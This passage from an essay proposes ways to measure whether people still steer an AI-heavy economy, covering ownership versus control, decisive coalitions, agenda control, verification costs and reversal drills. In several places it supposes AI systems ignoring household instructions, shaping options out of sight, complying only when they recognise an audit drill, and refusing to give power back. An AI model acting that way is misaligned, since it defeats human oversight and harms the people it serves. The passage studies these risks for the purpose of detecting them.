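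According to IANS, Barr said that competition has so far kept access to AI fairly broad and that smaller, cheaper models may meet many companies' needs. But Barr's July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), also gives reasons to expect concentration. Companies with more data and computing power can build better models and use them to speed up their own research.

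Wealth data would probably show whether a few AI companies keep the profits or competition erodes them. Shareholders' wealth rises in the first case, while in the second AI shares are worth less and much of the gain goes to customers through lower prices. But these data track how people divide the gains among themselves, not how much they delegate to AI. Delegation could be greatest if AI is cheap for everyone, since every household and small business could then afford to let AI make its decisions.

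### Owning without deciding

Wealth statistics record who owns an asset, but somebody else often decides what happens to it:

| Arrangement | Who gains if the shares rise | Who decides how to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that a household holds directly | the household | the household |
| Company whose founder has extra votes | all shareholders | mostly the founder |
| Index fund | the fund's investors | usually the fund manager |
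| Traditional pension fund | mainly the employer, since benefits are fixed | trustees or the managers they hire |
| Trust that an AI system manages | the beneficiaries | the AI system, within the trust's rules |

Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those shares have ten votes each while the other 90 have one. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, with 10% of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind. Wealth data would show the founder's 10% stake but not the majority of votes.

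Asset managers influence companies that they mostly don't own. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in 2019 that the three largest managers of index funds cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Some managers have since let investors choose between voting policies, but few small investors follow individual votes. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19% of US families owned stocks directly in 2025.

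AI can take over shareholder voting without any change in who owns the shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset management division would replace its outside advisers on US shareholder votes with an in-house AI tool. People at the firm can still set its voting policy, but if they stopped checking the tool's recommendations, the wealth data would not change.

Control can even become more concentrated while ownership becomes more equal. If every household in a country had the same amount of money in a single fund that owned every company, the top 1% would hold exactly 1% of the wealth. But whoever ran the fund could appoint the management of every company, and households would have influence only if they could replace the fund's managers or change their instructions.

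### Norway and the oil states

Some countries already have something close to such a fund. Norway, for example, invests its oil revenue in a fund worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per person. Parliament sets the rules, the central bank manages the investments, and the government aims to spend no more each year than the fund's expected long-run return after inflation, which is about 3%, or $10,500 per person. Because the state owns the fund, statistics on household wealth exclude it and make ownership look more unequal than it is.

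In Equatorial Guinea, as in Norway, the state owns the oil, which legally belongs to the public. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per person, but much of its population stayed poor. President Teodoro Obiang has ruled since a coup in 1979, and unlike Norwegians, people there have had no realistic way to vote out the politicians who decide how to use the oil.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself causes autocracy. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic, possibly because governments with oil money can do without taxes and spend more on patronage and security. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. They argue that many oil states would have been autocracies without it.

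The question matters for AI because a government that owned highly profitable AI systems could also do without its citizens' taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can manage large public wealth well, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. It also still needs its workers, because its oil fund pays for only about a quarter of government spending and most of the rest comes from taxes on an ordinary economy. No existing oil state shows how a democracy would fare if the government no longer needed anyone's work.

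### Paper wealth in the two invented economies

The same people own the same assets in economies A and B. If asset prices are also the same, every measure of concentration is the same in both economies, so the indicator fails the discrimination test.

Concentration can also rise without people losing any influence to machines. If the richest 1% of people in A bought everyone else's shares, they would own 100% of stocks, and their votes would still take effect. Most people would lose influence over companies, but to other people. In B, by contrast, the top 1%'s share could stay flat for decades while shareholders' votes had no effect.

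Share prices could make the comparison even more misleading. Companies in B reinvest most of what they earn. If investors value them for their computing centers and growing sales, share prices could rise faster in B than in A, and households in B would look richer. One household could sell its shares to another, but households as a group couldn't turn this wealth into more consumption, because the companies' systems would keep reinvesting the earnings.

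Share prices in B would collapse if investors realized that they would never receive the profits. Since rich households own most stocks, official figures would then show wealth becoming more equal.

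## Measures of whether people can still steer the economy

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that AI adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people influence from uses that take it away. In its example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, an adoption statistic would be at its maximum, but programmers might still decide exactly what their software does. The objection applies to Gondauri and Batiashvili's indicators, such as growth in AI investment and adoption, which could rise equally fast in the invented economies A and B.

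The post recommends interviewing people who use AI in a particular job to learn what the adoption figures mean for that job. It also suggests more direct evidence: formal measures of power, people's ability to predict what a system will do, people's own reports, and tests of whether human approval is only a formality.

### Power, prediction and self-reports

One formal measure of power is how well someone could achieve many different goals from their current position, on average, if they always made the best possible choice. According to the post, a person with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful without knowing what the buttons do. If the remote has ten buttons, each with a different outcome, someone who knows the buttons always gets the outcome they want, while someone who guesses gets it one time in ten. Both get the maximum score because the measure assumes the best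 choice. Shareholders who can vote but can't tell what a proposal would do are in a similar position to the person who guesses.

Prediction is easier to test. A household could list beforehand what it expects its agent to buy, and a researcher could compare the list with what the agent bought. The post gives the example of an artist, who has more power when realizing a particular vision than when choosing among AI-generated pictures. But people can also predict things they don't control. For example, a household in economy B might learn to predict perfectly that its agent will ignore its requests.

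Self-reports are easy to collect, but people often fail to notice when an agent serves them badly, as the e-book and trading experiments showed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated real conversations with the AI assistant Claude instead of asking users how they felt. Their scale covers the potential for AI to distort a user's picture of reality, value judgments and actions. Someone who occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values gets a mild rating, while someone who regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong gets a moderate one. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

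Severe potential for distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate the more disempowering conversations higher. Satisfaction could therefore rise as people lose influence. The study covers only one assistant, and it rates the potential for disempowerment rather than how much influence people have actually lost.

### Testing whether approval is a formality

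When a board approves everything an AI system proposes, as at the large firm in the earlier example, its record doesn't show whether the directors are paying attention. The post suggests testing this by sending the people in charge some examples they ought to reject and seeing whether they do.

A few planted mistakes are enough to test whether a board is checking carefully. If careful directors would catch 80% of planted mistakes, they would miss five in a row only about 1 time in 3,000 (0.2^5). A board that approves all five is almost certainly not checking carefully, unless the mistakes are unusually hard to spot.

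A commenter on the post points out that oversight can also fail when people notice a problem but say nothing because they fear liability, or when their organization responds too slowly. A planted mistake tests whether someone notices a problem in a proposal, but an auditor would also have to check what happens after they object.

### Counting who can decide

Even attentive people can lose influence if they no longer have the deciding votes. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They focus on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

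Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose five people decide by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If two AI systems each get a vote too, a majority takes four votes out of seven. Of the 35 minimal coalitions that result, five contain only people, 20 include one AI and ten include both.

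| Voters | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 people and 2 AI systems | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 people | 3 | 2 | 3 |

These cases illustrate two of the ways Moon and Boudreaux expect human agency to erode. When two AI systems gain votes by replacing two of the five people, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes. When two people lose their votes without being replaced, every coalition still consists only of people, but fewer people decide.

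The share of all-human coalitions can exaggerate a loss of influence. It falls from 100% to 14% when the two AI systems join the five people, but any four people who agree can still outvote everyone else. The AI systems can change the result only when the people split 3–2. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 62.5% of the time, and two AI systems that voted together would decide every one of those votes. The AI systems would matter much less if the people usually agreed.

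Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. If its only member is an AI system, people have no say. But the coalition could also be a human dictator, or five people who can act only unanimously, so the end state is a sign of AI control only if the coalition includes an AI system.

Researchers could apply this method fairly directly to company boards, committees and parliaments. Applying it to markets would be harder, because markets have no list of voters and no rule for combining the choices behind millions of separate purchases.

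### When AI chooses the options

The third route is agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the options that people choose from. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) describes it as practically invisible, because people don't know about the options the AI has left out.

Suppose a company's five directors can pay a dividend, build a factory or build a data center. They rank the options like this:

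| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | dividend | factory | data center |
| Two | factory | data center | dividend |
| One | data center | dividend | factory |

An AI system has no vote on a five-member board, but it picks which two of three options the board votes on. The dividend beats the factory 3–2, the factory beats the data center 4–1, and the data center beats the dividend 3–2. The system can therefore get any of the three results by picking the right pair. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people, so the coalition count shows no loss of human influence.

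Agenda control doesn't require AI. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) gives the example of a hiring committee in which two members, Alan and Betty, want to consider different issues. The committee would hire a candidate named John if it used Alan's list of issues, but would reach no clear decision if it used Betty's.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a way to detect some cases where people can't steer an AI system's decisions. It treats the system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, then checks whether the rule has certain desirable properties. One is non-imposition, which means that any option can win if people's preferences favor it. The paper suggests scoring such yes-or-no properties by degree. For instance, a purchasing system that would never recommend four of ten qualified suppliers, whatever its users wanted, might score 60%.

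A simpler test, which goes beyond these papers, would be to show people the full list of options in a random sample of decisions. If they often chose an option the AI would have left out, its shortlists would be affecting the results. When there are too many options to list, people could write down their own ideas before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux does this when using AI, out of concern about accepting whatever the model suggests.

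### What people can afford to check

Checking AI's work takes time and expertise. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. In their model, firms automate a task when AI costs less than a worker. People can afford to verify the result when this costs less than the available budget. The cost depends on three things:

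cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a startup was a good investment. In the model, a delay ten times as long makes verification ten times as expensive. More experienced people can judge a result sooner, but hiring them can still cost more overall if their wages rise faster than their experience.

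Consider 100 invented tasks:

| | People can afford to verify | People can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a worker | 45 | 25 |
| AI costs more than a worker | 15 | 15 |

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI is the cheaper option for 70 and people can afford to verify 60. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, ten percentage points here, the measurability gap. But people still do 15 of the 60 verifiable tasks, so AI does 45 tasks that people can afford to verify and 25 that they can't. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from these 25 unverified tasks rather than from the gap. A more useful indicator is the verified share of AI work, which is 45 ÷ 70, or 64%.

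They expect the gap to widen because more computing power lets AI do more tasks, which leaves people with less of the practice that helps them learn to judge work. In a simplified version of the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend working and practicing. If that time falls by two-thirds, verification eventually costs three times as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

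Firms could also use AI to check AI, but the checker may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves five. If the checker can't detect 30 of the mistakes and catches 90% of the other 20, it leaves 32. In both cases, the firm could report that it had verified 100% of its AI's work.

Statisticians could extend the model by estimating the verified share from a random sample of completed tasks. For each task, an auditor would look for evidence that a qualified person had checked the result and had enough time to do so. If 240 of 400 tasks passed, the estimate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about five points. Planting mistakes in the work would help measure how good the checks were. If reviewers caught 70% of the mistakes in the 60% of tasks they checked, they would catch about 42% of all mistakes.

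People may leave work unverified, like spending unreviewed, simply because they trust the systems. In economy B, people could verify every result and repeatedly find that the systems had not followed their instructions. Verification can detect a problem, but people also need a way to correct it.

### Household consumption as a share of output

Catalini and colleagues expect misaligned, unverified AI work to consume resources that could otherwise go to households or useful investment. Measured output could then grow quickly while household consumption stagnated, a gap that existing national accounts could show. In the two invented economies, household consumption ends at 70% of output in A and 40% in B.

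China's share is already close to B's, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Household consumption in 2023 was about 40% of GDP in China, 68% in the United States and 52% in the European Union, according to World Bank figures that Caixin Global (2025) cites. The definition of consumption matters a great deal, since including government-provided services raises China's figure to 56.6%.

The Chinese government has long favored industry over consumption. Investment rose from 28% of GDP in 2001 to 44% in 2014 and was later 40%, according to Asia Society's *The Stakes*. *Boosting consumption* (Wain-Williams, 2026) explains that property investment, infrastructure and exports have made up for low household spending. Households receive a relatively small share of national income and spend relatively little of it, according to another Caixin Global analysis. The property slump and weak social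 safety net have also made consumers less willing to spend (Garcia-Macia, 2026, *How China’s Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*).

People can change these conditions through policy. Xinhua's *China targets 60-trln-yuan retail sales, consumption-driven growth during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that China's government plans to significantly increase household consumption's share of GDP. The International Monetary Fund estimates that its recommended reforms could raise that share by about four percentage points in five years, according to New Kerala's *IMF Urges China to Boost Consumption with Fiscal Push, Social Reforms*.

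The consumption share can also rise because other spending falls. In the first nine months of 2026, China's fixed-asset investment fell 7.2% from a year earlier, while retail sales of goods and services rose 2.6%, according to Global Times' *China’s top economic planner to work on new action plan* (2026). Such changes tend to raise the consumption share, but they don't mean that households have gained control over anything.

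Household consumption is a smaller share of GDP in Ireland than in China, largely because the profits of foreign companies inflate Ireland's GDP. A share of 40% is therefore weak evidence of disempowerment. A large fall within one country would be more informative, especially if consumption kept lagging behind output for decades. In economy B, consumption rises only 14% while output doubles. Chinese households have received a small share of output, but their real spending has grown by 9% a year, according to Asia Society, a rate at which it doubles in about eight years.

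China's low consumption share still reflects a limit on households' influence, since they have less direct say over what the economy produces when officials and companies direct two-fifths of output into investment. But the share can't show whether the missing influence has gone to other people or to machines. It also misses cases in which households consume plenty but their agents choose the wrong things.

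### Whether production follows what people want

A measure of responsiveness would show what happens when people change their minds. Such a measure would go beyond existing proposals, and the numbers here are invented. For purchases, a simple version would be:

responsiveness = percentage change in output ÷ percentage change in the amount households want at current prices

If households want 10% more bus travel and the service grows by 9%, responsiveness is 0.9. If it grows by 1%, responsiveness is 0.1. We expect the higher figure in economy A and the lower one in economy B.

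To measure whether people can still steer the economy, researchers would need changes in demand that didn't start with sellers or AI agents. A health warning about a particular food could cause such a change. If households said in a survey that they wanted 20% less of it, researchers could check whether production fell over the following months. The survey would be necessary because an AI agent that ignored the warning would keep placing the same orders, and demand would appear unchanged in sales data.

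Some industries respond slowly even when people are fully in charge. Builders need years to add housing, and apple growers have to wait for trees to mature. Comparing an industry's current responsiveness with its own past is therefore more useful than comparing it with other industries.

High responsiveness in consumer markets doesn't by itself show that people can still steer the economy. AI-run firms might supply exactly what households order while devoting a growing share of output to AI operations. Households would then have full influence over a shrinking part of the economy, and only consumption's share of output would show the decline.

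### Whether people can reverse a decision

People also influence the economy by undoing decisions, such as an automatic price increase or a switch to a new supplier. RAND's Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that people have given up, so it helps to record what happens after an override too:

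| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people ordered a company to reverse | 50 | 50 |
| Reversals that took effect within a month | 47 | 8 |
| Reversals still in effect a year later | 45 | 3 |

In the example, the two economies differ on this measure almost by definition, because reversals usually work in A and usually fail in B. In a real economy, a fair sample of reversals is hard to get, because people may order only small ones that they expect to succeed, or none at all.

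Regular drills would help test whether people can still reverse decisions. An auditor could pick decisions at random, ask managers to reverse them, and check the result. Reversing a real decision could be expensive, so most drills would have to involve modest sums or decisions that are easy to restore. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

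### What it would cost to take decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people with the right skills and knowledge. A company could estimate the cost from the number of people it would need, the time to train them, and the sales it would lose in the meantime. Suppose an AI system schedules deliveries for a company that once employed 40 schedulers and still has five. If hiring and training 35 more would take nine months and cost 6% of a year's revenue, the company could still return to human scheduling. If the remaining five had also left, with nobody else to train new schedulers, the company might have no realistic way to return.

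The cost of removing AI helps to show whether a loss of human influence could become permanent. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. A cost estimate covers the lost skills and the difficulty of removal, but not the possibility that AI systems keep power.

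The cost of reverting to human workers might also rise suddenly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose shared knowledge depends on its members' own efforts to learn. AI agents give people good answers, which reduces their reason to learn. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, explains that moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The model can also have a tipping point, because shared knowledge needs continuing human effort. A company that could afford to revert one year might find hardly any qualified people left a few years later.

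Going back to older ways of working also becomes more expensive during ordinary productivity growth. Farming without tractors would be ruinously expensive today, but farmers still decide where the tractors go. The relevant cost is the cost of taking decisions back from AI, such as which crops to grow, rather than the cost of doing all the work by hand.

### Data, gaming and baselines

The consumption share costs almost nothing to track, because statistical offices already publish it. The other measures mostly need private records or new experiments. If auditors ran 20 reversal drills at each of 500 companies, at $2,000 per drill, one round would cost $20 million. A large country could afford that, but companies would have to give auditors access to their systems, and many would refuse unless the law required it.

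Companies could also prepare for the tests. A board that expects planted mistakes might read proposals carefully only during an audit, and an AI system that recognizes a drill might comply only then. Secret, randomly timed tests would make this harder. Using several measures at once would also help, because a company that made reversals easy during drills would still have to explain why its customers' requests had no effect.

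The lack of baselines is harder to solve. Long before AI, people's instructions often had no effect. Even if most citizens want a company to shut down a data center, a democracy may not be able to force the closure quickly, because the law also protects the company. A responsiveness score of 0.6 could therefore be normal in one industry and alarming in another.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studying the same systems over time might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. The same approach could work in the economy if the baseline is measured early. For example, a company could test its AI-run scheduling against its employees' scheduling and record how quickly it can switch back, but only while it still employs people who can do the work.
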